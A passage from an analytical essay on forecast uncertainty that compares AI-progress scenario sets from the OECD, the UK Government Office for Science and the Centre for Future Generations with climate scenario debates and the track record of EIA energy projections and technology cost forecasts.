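An average of models can't fall outside the range of their forecasts. An analyst who had combined the seven-month exponential with the single S-curve would have forecast between 5 and 7.6 hours for April 2026, whatever the weights. The entire interval for Mythos Preview is above that range. Averaging would have helped only if the analyst had included a faster curve. Analysts can reserve some probability for "other", but Draper admits that nobody knows how much to reserve or which outcomes to assign it to.

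Adding more models does little if they share their assumptions. Suppose each of n models has an error with standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average's error is then

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If each model has a typical error of s, the average of ten independent models has a typical error of 0.32s. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, that rises to 0.91s, and even an unlimited number of models would only reduce it to 0.89s. The spread of the forecasts also understates this error. Their standard deviation is only about 0.45s, half the actual error of the average, because a shared mistake moves all the forecasts together. Climate forecasters have a similar problem. The working paper *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions*, on twenty-first century temperature and precipitation, finds that existing methods understate uncertainty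 partly because they explore model error too little.

Moss's four trends all use METR's tasks and treat the recorded human times as exact, which Moss says makes every interval too narrow. They also extrapolate past progress using only the date, not compute. If compute growth slowed in 2028, all three growing trends would probably be too fast, and averaging them would not correct the error.

A forecaster needs to vary the curve and the drivers together, as Whitfill and colleagues did when they tested a flattening curve. Combining two compute paths with two curves gives four forecasts, and the largest delay appears only when both the compute path and the curve change.

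## Scenario planning and what its sets of futures claim

Scenario planners also combine several uncertainties, but most want to prepare decision makers for surprises rather than estimate how likely each outcome is. A set of scenarios can prepare decision makers well and still be a poor guide to the range of possible outcomes.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn developed scenarios for military planning at RAND in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had fought a war that he could study, so Kahn wrote out step by step how one might begin and looked for points where a government could still prevent it. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener extended the method to whole societies. They described a "surprise-free" future in which current trends continued, followed by several variations. They did not expect the surprise-free future to come true, since some surprises are almost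 certain over three decades.

Pierre Wack led similar work at the oil company Shell and described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). In the early 1970s, Shell's planners examined what each group in the oil market wanted. Some exporting countries already earned more from oil than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output to meet growing demand. The planners warned managers to expect a sharp price rise, and between October 1973 and January 1974 the price roughly quadrupled. The case made scenario planning famous, but it is a single success, reported by Wack himself.

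Wack thought little of scenarios that only put different numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel. Managers learn nothing from them about what moves the price. Three scenarios in which compute grows by a factor of 2.5, 3.6 or 5 a year have the same weakness. In a companion article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), Wack also warned against three scenarios that vary along a single dimension, because many managers will treat the middle one as the forecast.

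### Crossing two uncertainties

The best-known way to add a second dimension is the two-axis method. The consultancy Global Business Network, which the former Shell planner Peter Schwartz co-founded in 1987, did much to popularise it. Suppose a government department has to decide whether to build its own AI computing centre or rent capacity from foreign companies until 2030. It would work through these steps:

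1. List the drivers that could affect the decision, such as AI capability, access to the best systems, security, public trust and trade restrictions.
2. Rank each driver by its importance and its uncertainty. Important but predictable drivers go into every scenario.
3. Choose two drivers that are both important and uncertain, here capability and access, and define the ends of each axis. Capability improves slowly or quickly, and the best systems are either widely available or controlled by a few companies.
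4. Cross the axes to get four futures, and write a storyline for each.
5. Test both options in all four. Renting looks risky if progress is fast and a few companies control access, while an expensive centre may be wasted if progress is slow and cheap systems are everywhere.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses this design, crossing AI advancement with talent development to describe four job markets in 2030. In "Supercharged Progress", for example, AI makes exponential breakthroughs and workers are widely prepared to use it.

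The axes determine which differences between scenarios a set can show. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first of the office's two sets of AI scenarios, used five axes and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
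| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the department had used only capability and access, AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge would have fallen in the same corner, and it would have written only one of them. In the first, fairly narrow systems work as intended but put people out of work. In the second, one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. If the department had used only safety and cooperation, Knife's Edge would have landed next to AI Disappoints, although Knife's Edge scores 5 on capability and AI Disappoints scores 1.

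A grid also describes extremes and leaves out the middle. If the two drivers are independent and normally distributed, and each corner covers outcomes more than one standard deviation from the centre on both axes, the four corners together contain about 10% of outcomes. The most likely kind of future, within one standard deviation of the centre on both axes, accounts for 47% of outcomes but has no storyline.

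The four corners may not be equally plausible either, though the grid gives them boxes of the same size. The Government Office for Science advises choosing independent axes, but it also expects higher capability to go with more concentrated access. If each axis is equally likely to end high or low and the correlation between them is −0.6, fast progress has a 40% probability of occurring with concentrated access and a 10% probability of occurring with wide access.

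### Three sets for AI in 2030

Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD, mainly vary the speed of progress across their four scenarios. They illustrate the scenarios by extending METR's time horizons from GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Progress Continues, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, it takes 10% less time. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing.

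The two outer paths are weak bounds. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up per doubling relatively arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the most advanced scenario would arrive in 2027, and if it came only 3% faster, in 2034. At the other end, the plateau is at about four and a half hours. It was only one illustration of a stall, and the paper used information up to October 2025. But by April 2026, two months after the paper appeared, the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was already 8.5 hours.

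The OECD set also includes two variants of each scenario, such as "Forgetful AI", which learns poorly from experience, and "Digital-Only AI", which lacks physical skills. The variants change which abilities AI systems have, but no scenario varies who controls the systems, how safe they are or how widely people use them, so the set mainly covers uncertainty about capability.

The Government Office for Science varies much more in its second set of scenarios, published in June 2026, which has six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories.

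- On the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share this trajectory.
- On the middle one, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. This is the level in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.
- On the fastest, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only Take-Off follows it.

The pairs show that a forecast could get the capability level right and still be badly wrong about the economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, real wages rise for the majority and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable but displaces many workers, consumers spend less and growth falls.

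The set has no counterpart to Take-Off in which AI surpasses experts and remains secure. The Office also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI spreads more widely, although high capability could coexist with low adoption.

The third set is *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. It places them on two axes, the speed of progress and how far one dominant actor controls the most advanced AI. The Centre says that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

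The two axes simplify a larger analysis. According to the Centre for Future Generations, its team started with 25 parameters and kept nine, including whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether a binding international agreement exists. Each of the nine has a yes-or-no answer, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

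A single judgement can remove a large part of such a space. The Centre ruled out combinations in which the US and Chinese governments enter an all-out AI race without automated AI research, arguing that without such automation, AI would not become enough of a security priority. That rule alone eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. It is open to doubt, because the Government Office for Science reports that governments already increasingly treat AI as a national security imperative.

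The Centre also dropped drivers such as chip shortages, a global recession and a public backlash because it regarded them as "upstream", meaning that they act mainly through the nine drivers it kept. Leaving out a recession is reasonable if it matters only by delaying automated research, but less so if it also changes how companies use AI.

The Centre's scenarios also pair fast compute growth with fast AI progress, and pairing high values this way can make a range too wide. Training compute initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, and growth then slows most in Plateau. The Centre stresses that capability doesn't follow directly from compute, but it has no scenario in which AI takes off while compute grows slowly.

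| Set | What varies | Slowest future | Fastest future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed and profile of capability growth | Capabilities stay close to those of late 2025 | AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | Progress slows, but AI writes nearly all code | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
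| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no parameters, summarised on two axes | Progress levels off and AI remains a set of narrow tools | Automated research leads to superintelligence |

None of the three organisations claims to cover every plausible future. Hobbs and colleagues state that their scenarios are not collectively exhaustive, although they call the span between them a plausible range. The Government Office for Science similarly defines scores of 1 and 5 as the bounds of what is plausible on each axis. The Centre for Future Generations left out a future it considered plausible, in which anyone can download and modify powerful open-weight models but there is no large-scale misuse. It judged this future less relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small.

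Even if the range on each axis is plausible, the ranges together may fail to contain the actual future. If each of the UK's six ranges had a 90% chance of containing the outcome and the uncertainties were independent, the chance that all six did would be only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%. The sets also differ in the lowest level of capability they include. In the UK set, even the lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so a department that relied on this set would not test its plans against the stall that Hobbs and colleagues consider plausible.

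### What the UK changed

The Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, dated the report January 2024 and published it in April 2025. Fourteen months later it published a replacement set, with an annex that matches the old scenarios to the new ones.

Part of the old set's range covered a level of capability that the best systems passed years before the target date of 2030. In its low case, AI Disappoints, systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks, and usually need close human oversight. The scenario depended on investors abandoning AI in 2025, but the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and developers trained models to reason and to act as agents. In the new low case, Slow Burn, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity by 2030.

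The capability score for the Wild West scenario, renamed Open Frontier, fell from 3 to 1. The Government Office for Science scores capability relative to the present, so a future that once represented moderate progress now represents a slowdown. The scores are only rough, however. Slow Burn's access score is 2 in the annex but 3 in its storyline.

Other changes corrected the design. The first set combined the use of AI with its effect on jobs, so it had no separate score for a world where nearly everyone uses AI but few people lose their jobs. The second set treats labour displacement as a separate uncertainty and adds Augmented Growth, a scenario in which AI spreads widely and creates many new jobs. The Office also raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario about mass job losses, a correction that didn't depend on news from 2024 or 2025, because so many jobs could disappear only if many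 companies adopted AI.

The first set excluded largely favourable futures because it was meant to test policies against difficulties. Its range was therefore skewed towards unfavourable outcomes, and a reader who took it as a forecast would have been too pessimistic.

The scenarios did better on open models. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a chip shortage in 2025 pushes open-source developers towards methods that need less compute, and they reach the frontier in the late 2020s. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a cheaply trained open-weight model. The scenario had different actors and a later breakthrough, but it allowed for scarce compute leading to better methods. In a set that varied only compute, a chip shortage could only have slowed progress.

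### The dispute over probabilities

Climate scientists argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities long before AI forecasters did. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. It used them in its 2001 assessment to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that policymakers cannot judge a risk without knowing how likely it is, and that if experts refuse to estimate the probabilities, users will make up their own with less knowledge. Schneider combined a few emissions scenarios with estimates of how strongly the climate responds, weighted every combination equally, and showed that the apparent chance of dangerous warming depended on which combinations he included.

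Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). Physical scientists can often estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun a century of population growth, politics and invention. People also respond to forecasts, which can change the outcome. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that experts' guesses would give a false impression of precision and hide the uncertainty the scenarios were meant to show.

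Schneider's prediction about users soon came true. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Their method was transparent, but the IPCC had not chosen its scenarios to be equally likely.

Equal weights would be just as arbitrary for the AI sets. With them, AI progress would have a 25% chance of stalling in the OECD set and no chance in the UK set. A take-off would have a 20% chance in the UK set, because one of the five scenarios describes it. If the Government Office for Science had written two take-off scenarios, as it did for the other trajectories, that chance would rise to 33% without any new evidence.

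The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is one AI set that states probabilities. Its three projections for the next 36 months differ only in the speed of progress, and in August 2026 it gave Plateau a probability of 5%. Readers can dispute that figure and, if the institute makes enough such forecasts, eventually compare them with outcomes. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. Its report still calls non-disruptive scenarios "unlikely", a claim that would be easier to challenge if it included a number.

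Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that such probabilities are only judgements. But a government with a limited budget must also judge likelihood when it decides how much to spend on preparing for each future, even if nobody writes that judgement down. Methods such as robust decision making, which looks for policies that work acceptably across many futures, reduce the need for exact probabilities.

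### Why detailed storylines are persuasive

Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised storylines themselves in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008). Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely, because more things have to happen for it to come true. Readers may then give a few vivid futures too much weight and overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome.

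In Slow Burn, for example, AI progress slows after 2028, a market correction hits that year, populist parties campaign against AI, and cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 24%. With ten such details it would be under 3%. The scenario can still be useful, but we can infer little about the chance of a slowdown from the scenario's low probability, because a slowdown could happen without any of the other events.

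Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the mistake with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a conference in 1982, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension.

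People also underestimate whatever a set leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed participants a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Participants who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" a probability of about 8%. Another group saw the diagram without several major causes, which should have raised "all other problems" to about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. A warning that a set of scenarios is not exhaustive may therefore have little effect on readers who see only the scenarios.

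Morgan and Keith recommend starting from the outcome. An AI forecaster could divide the possible time horizons at the end of 2030 into ranges, list several routes to each, and only then estimate probabilities. A very long horizon might result from fast compute growth, a better training method, or AI systems that speed up research. Listing several routes makes it harder to confuse the probability of an outcome with the probability of one story that leads to it. The weakness is that a time horizon does not indicate who controls the systems or how people react to them, which the UK storylines describe in detail.

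### What scenarios do to confidence

Experiments have found that scenarios can make people either less or more confident. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges around uncertain quantities before and after they worked with scenarios. The ranges generally widened. People's ranges tend to be too narrow, and Schoemaker saw scenarios as a way to counter this bias with another. In his view, a coherent story seems more believable than it should, which makes people take unfamiliar outcomes seriously.

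Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek measured confidence in two ways in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996). Participants read scenarios, made forecasts, said how confident they were and gave ranges. The two measures did not move together. Reading scenarios could raise participants' stated confidence, while scenarios that pointed in different directions led them to give wider ranges. A planner who uses only one measure could therefore miss a change in the other.

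Philip Tetlock reports a more serious problem in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists and non-specialists considered possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. When they worked through detailed scenarios, they raised the probabilities of many of them, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas and see several sides of a question. In Tetlock's main study, foxes had been better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but they were also better at imagining how each future could happen. Quebec did not secede, so any probability participants added to secession made their forecasts worse.

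Tversky and Derek Koehler measured the same inflation with a simpler question in *Support Theory* (1994). On average, students gave a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. When the question was split into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the estimates added up to 73%. Splitting the question about unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%, so the six detailed estimates summed to 126%. The true figures were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so the added detail made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes less accurate.

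The results differ partly because the tasks have different constraints. People can widen a range by lowering the bottom and raising the top, with no offsetting change needed. But when they raise the probability of one future, they have to lower the probability of another, and they often forget to do so if they consider the futures one by one.

Rescaling the probabilities to 100% undoes only part of the effect. Suppose an official gives the four OECD scenarios probabilities of 10% for a stall, 40% for slower progress, 35% for continued progress and 15% for acceleration. A workshop on the two most dramatic futures then leads the official to double the first and last to 20% and 30%, which brings the total to 125%. After rescaling, the probabilities are 16%, 32%, 28% and 24%. The combined probability of the two extremes has risen from 25% to 40%, and a range based on the new probabilities would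 be wider.

Giving extreme outcomes more weight can therefore both widen a range and inflate a probability. The workshop helped if the official had neglected the extremes, but did harm if 25% was about right. Only a record of past forecasts can show which is more likely, and a scenario exercise doesn't provide one.

Organisers can at least keep the totals from exceeding 100% by defining the futures so that exactly one will occur and asking for all the probabilities together. The UK's three capability trajectories would work for this if the boundaries between them were clear. Its five scenarios would not work, because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of several.

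## Energy and technology forecasts compared with outcomes

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, publishes the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which projects American energy production, consumption and prices decades ahead. Each edition has a central projection and a set of side cases, most of which change only a few drivers. Enough of the projected years have passed to check how often the outcome fell between the lowest and highest cases.

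### How EIA builds its cases

EIA runs every case through the National Energy Modeling System, which has separate modules for fuel supply, electricity and each group of energy users. An outside model of the US economy supplies the projection of economic growth. EIA feeds its energy results back into that model and repeats the process until the two models' results are consistent.

The central case, formerly the Reference case, is now the Counterfactual Baseline. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), it assumes that the laws in force in December 2025 stay unchanged until 2050. Three pairs of side cases then move other assumptions up and down:

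| Side cases | What changes | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Yearly GDP growth (baseline 1.7%) | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Oil and gas supply | Output per well, undiscovered resources, technical improvement | 50% below baseline | 50% above baseline |
| Zero-carbon technology cost | Cost of building low-carbon power plants | Falls to 40% below baseline by 2050 | Stays at its 2025 level |

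The other four cases raise electricity demand from data centres or remove recent environmental rules. Earlier editions also included two oil price cases, which EIA left out in 2026.

The oil and gas cases vary three related inputs together, so they span a wider range than they would if each input were varied alone. But only one case combines two others, both about environmental rules, and no case combines fast economic growth with plentiful gas.

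The growth bounds are also close together. The US economy grew by 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025, so a repeat of those 25 years would only match the upper bound. EIA expects slower growth because the population and labour force are growing more slowly. That is a good reason to lower the baseline, but a weaker reason to set the upper bound at the historical average. EIA takes its three growth paths from the outside model and can't adjust them in small steps. It plans to develop cases with much higher and lower growth.

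### Building intervals from past errors

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the Outlook's past errors describe its uncertainty better than its side cases do. The study used projections from the 1982 to 2016 editions for 18 quantities, such as oil prices, gas production and electricity sales, and the actual values for 1985 to 2015.

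In the basic method, the analyst first calculates how far each old projection was from the actual value, as a percentage or, for prices, as a logarithm. The analyst then groups these errors by how many years ahead the projection looked, and uses the spread of the five-year errors, for example, as the uncertainty around the newest five-year projection.

The table gives the resulting 90% half-widths for six quantities, as percentages for physical quantities and as factors in either direction for prices. The calculation uses the standard deviations that Kaack and colleagues published for the 2016 edition and assumes normal errors.

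| | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Total energy consumption | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Natural gas production | 10% | 17% | 21% |
| Crude oil production | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| Natural gas price | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Oil price | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 4.9 times |

A five-year projection of $4 for a unit of natural gas would therefore have a 90% interval from about $1.50 to $11.

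Kaack and colleagues compared four versions of the method. One uses the past errors unchanged, including any tendency to be too high or too low. Another shifts them so that their median is zero. A third centers a normal curve on the projection and gives it the same standard deviation as the errors. The fourth also uses a normal curve, but bases its width on how much the quantity itself has changed over periods of the same length, so it needs no record of past forecasts.

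They trained these methods on data from 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the editions of 2003 to 2014, except 2009, when EIA revised the Reference case after publication but not the side cases. They compared the methods using the *continuous ranked probability score*, which measures how far a forecast distribution is from the outcome. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number forecast the score is the size of the error.

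Suppose the central forecast is 100, the side cases are 90 and 110, and the outcome is 130. The central forecast alone scores 30, where lower is better. The three cases with equal weights score 25.6, and a normal curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 20 scores 19.9. If the outcome is 100, the order reverses and the scores are 0, 2.2 and 4.7, so a forecaster can't do better just by making every range wide.

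### How the side cases did

For projections two to nine years ahead, the outcome fell between the lowest and highest case 13.7% of the time, averaged over the 18 quantities. This share varied between quantities but was generally very low. Kaack and colleagues took the highest and lowest value from any case in each year, which favored the projections because it gives a wider range than any single pair of cases.

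If the errors were normally distributed and the ranges were correctly centred, coverage of 13.7% would put the bounds only 0.17 standard deviations from the centre. The bounds of a 90% interval should be 1.645 standard deviations from the centre, so the ranges would have been almost ten times too narrow. This estimate is rough because many ranges were also off-centre, like the 1980 oil price forecasts that Draper analysed.

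Centring the forecasts better would have been hard. Kaack and colleagues tried correcting the Reference case by its median past error, but this made the forecast worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. For example, EIA had overestimated coal prices for a long period and then underestimated them. A forecaster who knows that errors can be large but can't predict their direction has to widen the range.

The normal curve based on past errors scored best for nine of the 18 quantities, and it beat the side cases by a statistically significant margin for all 18. The side cases did best on petroleum consumption, where none of the four methods had a better average score at longer horizons. For the other 17 quantities, at least one method was better than the side cases throughout the main test.

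Eighteen quantities at eight horizons give about 1,100 comparisons, but they come from only eleven editions and twelve years of outcomes. The 2008 financial crisis and the growth of shale gas affected many of these comparisons at once. Kaack and colleagues treated the scores as independent in their significance tests, so their stated confidence is probably too high. Even so, ranges with 90% coverage would be extremely unlikely to do this badly.

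### How far outside the range outcomes can fall

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the forecast range, does not show how far the other outcomes fall outside it. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examined the size of the errors in past forecasts for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy. It found that a normal distribution failed to describe how often extreme errors occurred. A triangular distribution, which rises from a low estimate to a best guess and falls to a high estimate, did even worse because it gives any value outside its end points a probability of zero.

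They proposed a distribution with heavier tails and a single parameter, which the analyst estimates from past forecasts. Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, describe the chance of large errors with an exponential function. In a simplified version, the chance of an error larger than x stated standard deviations is

exp(−x/s)

where s reflects how badly forecasters have underestimated their errors. If s is 1, an error of more than three standard deviations has a 5% chance, compared with 0.27% under a normal distribution. A 95% interval must then extend 3.0 standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.96, so the analyst has to widen it by about half. If s is 2, it must be three times as wide.

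This is compatible with the success of the normal curve in the 2017 study. Kaack and colleagues set the width of their curve from actual errors, so it already allowed for past overconfidence. Their score also depends mostly on the bulk of the distribution, and with about 30 past errors per horizon they had few extreme cases. They acknowledge that a normal curve may underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. A company that wants a typical range for its electricity costs can reasonably use the normal curve, but one that would go bankrupt if gas prices quadrupled needs the heavier tails.

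### Why outcomes fell outside the cases

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares outcomes with both the Reference case and the side cases in editions back to 2005. It presents the comparison in charts and text, without coverage rates, but it explains the main misses.

In its natural gas projections, EIA varied the right driver but set the bounds too close together. From about 2008, drilling companies used longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing to extract gas from shale much more cheaply. Production rose faster than in nearly all the cases, and in some years it exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumes more resources and faster technical progress.

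The same technology also transformed oil production, but the high and low supply cases generally contained the outcome for oil. Even so, the projections that assumed plentiful resources underestimated how quickly production would rise and net imports would fall. The same pair of cases can therefore be wide enough for one fuel and too narrow for another.

Most of the cases in effect omitted cheap gas as a driver of coal consumption. Power companies replaced coal with gas in the 2010s, and environmental rules later led them to close more coal plants. Coal consumption fell faster than in the Reference case and most of the alternatives. The High Economic Growth case was often further from the outcome than the Reference case, because a larger economy in the model burns more coal. Varying economic growth more widely would have extended the range, but it would not have shown planners that gas might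 replace coal.

Total energy consumption has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, and was lower than the Outlook projected. This was partly because the economy grew more slowly after the 2008 crisis than EIA assumed, which the Low Economic Growth case could represent. But Americans also used less energy for each dollar of output, partly because of new efficiency standards and a shift towards less energy-intensive industries. From 2000 to 2025, total consumption fell by 0.1% a year while the economy grew by 2.2% a year. A set of cases that varies only GDP misses changes in the relationship between GDP and energy use.

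The core cases all assumed that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire on the dates set by law, but Congress extended them several times. Costs also fell quickly, and many states required utilities to buy renewable power. Since the 2010s, wind and solar generation has grown faster than in the Reference case. A case with cheaper solar panels would have covered part of the difference, but it would still have assumed that the subsidies ended on schedule. The climate policy analyst Nystrom (2025), in *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook*, similarly found that EIA's older model generally underestimated low-carbon energy and overestimated high-carbon energy, with a few exceptions.

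Some forecasts were accurate even though their assumptions about several drivers were wrong. Electricity prices stayed close to the Reference case because cheaper gas and renewables offset higher spending on equipment and regulation. Such offsets can make a range built from few drivers wide enough, but relying on them is risky. In the longer record that Kaack and colleagues used, a 90% interval for the electricity price ten years ahead would extend a factor of 1.6 above and below the forecast.

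### Experts, trends and the falling cost of technology

All these forecasts depend on how fast technology gets cheaper. Forecasters can ask experts for a range, or they can extend a past trend. Trend models often use *Moore's law*, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, or *Wright's law*, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If cost falls 20% with each doubling, three doublings reduce it by 49% and six reduce it by 74%. A forecaster who knows the percentage exactly can therefore still be badly wrong about cost by underestimating how much people will build.

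In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They took experts' ranges from earlier surveys and built ranges from four trend models using only data available at various past dates. They then compared both sets of ranges with the average costs observed in 2019, at most ten years later.

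The trend models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from a climate research institute whose economists took part, adds that the models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies. But for five of the six, 2019 costs were lower than both approaches' central forecasts.

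The experts' ranges were too narrow, and most were centred too high. The trend models' ranges were wider, which helped them contain the outcome, but most were also centred too high. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that policies, markets and public attitudes changed across the whole energy sector. Such a change makes many technologies cheaper at the same time, so the six results are not independent.

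The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because the experts made real forecasts, while the trend forecasts are hindcasts by researchers who already knew that costs had fallen. Some expert ranges contained the observed cost, and the researchers warn against concluding that models are always better. Their finding about the experts is still a common one. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges.

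Wind power shows how quickly a trend can change. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that over about five years, the cost of onshore wind energy fell by 35–46% per doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Most experts the laboratory surveyed in 2015 did not expect this. A model that varied future construction but kept the long-term rate would not have predicted it either.

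Solar power is the best-known case of a shared assumption. Many energy models set a minimum cost for solar power and limited how quickly companies could install panels. Actual costs repeatedly fell below that minimum. Under Wright's law, the two assumptions reinforce each other, because slow installation keeps costs high and high costs discourage installation. A modeller could vary fuel prices and economic growth in dozens of scenarios and still get too little solar power in all of them. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, a recent collection of cost data, many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

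These errors affect policy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts* (Way et al., 2022) used probabilistic forecasts based on past trends to estimate the cost of future energy systems. It found that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even without counting climate benefits. A government that relied on the older cost assumptions could have rejected such a policy as too expensive.

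Extending past trends can also fail, because even long trends can end. An official 1972 forecast reviewed by Berkeley Lab assumed that US energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year and reach 201 exajoules in 2000. Actual use was 105 exajoules. Scenarios with growth rates between 3% and 4% would still have had a low end of about 170.

A realistic range around a trend can be very wide. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) used solar costs from 1977 to 2009 to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. That range shows the expected size of the error. If the errors were normal on a logarithmic scale, it would contain only about 58% of outcomes, and a 90% interval would run from roughly 1.4 to 25 cents. For 2030, even the published range was 0.4 to 11 cents. Planners may find such wide ranges frustrating, but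 the alternative is to trust an expert's narrower one.

Another approach asks experts about things they are better at judging. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be adapted for each customer. Analysts then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. In a hindcast for solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. The hindcast covered only three technologies, but the method could help with new technologies that have no cost history.

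### Were the side cases meant as prediction intervals?

EIA never assigned probabilities to its side cases, which show how the model responds when certain inputs change. It describes the Outlook as a study of alternative futures rather than a set of predictions, and says the baseline should not be regarded as the most likely case. On this view, the 13.7% coverage rate is a criticism of readers who misused the cases rather than of EIA.

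EIA stated no probability for its projections, so they can't be judged against one. They also assume that current laws stay in place, so they aren't wrong just because Congress later changed those laws. But the shale boom and the financial crisis were not changes in energy law, and they would have surprised even readers who fully understood that assumption.

EIA has also encouraged the wider reading. It wrote in the 2017 edition that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections" through side cases, and in the 2026 edition that its cases represent "a range of outcomes for the U.S. energy system". Someone planning a power station could easily conclude that the highest and lowest gas prices on EIA's chart are sensible limits for a stress test.

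Kaack and colleagues also tested a more generous interpretation to allow for the objection. They treated the distance from the Reference case to the farthest side case as one standard deviation, so that about a third of outcomes should fall outside that range. The best method based on past data still beat this version with 95% confidence for every quantity except petroleum consumption, where the confidence was 74%.

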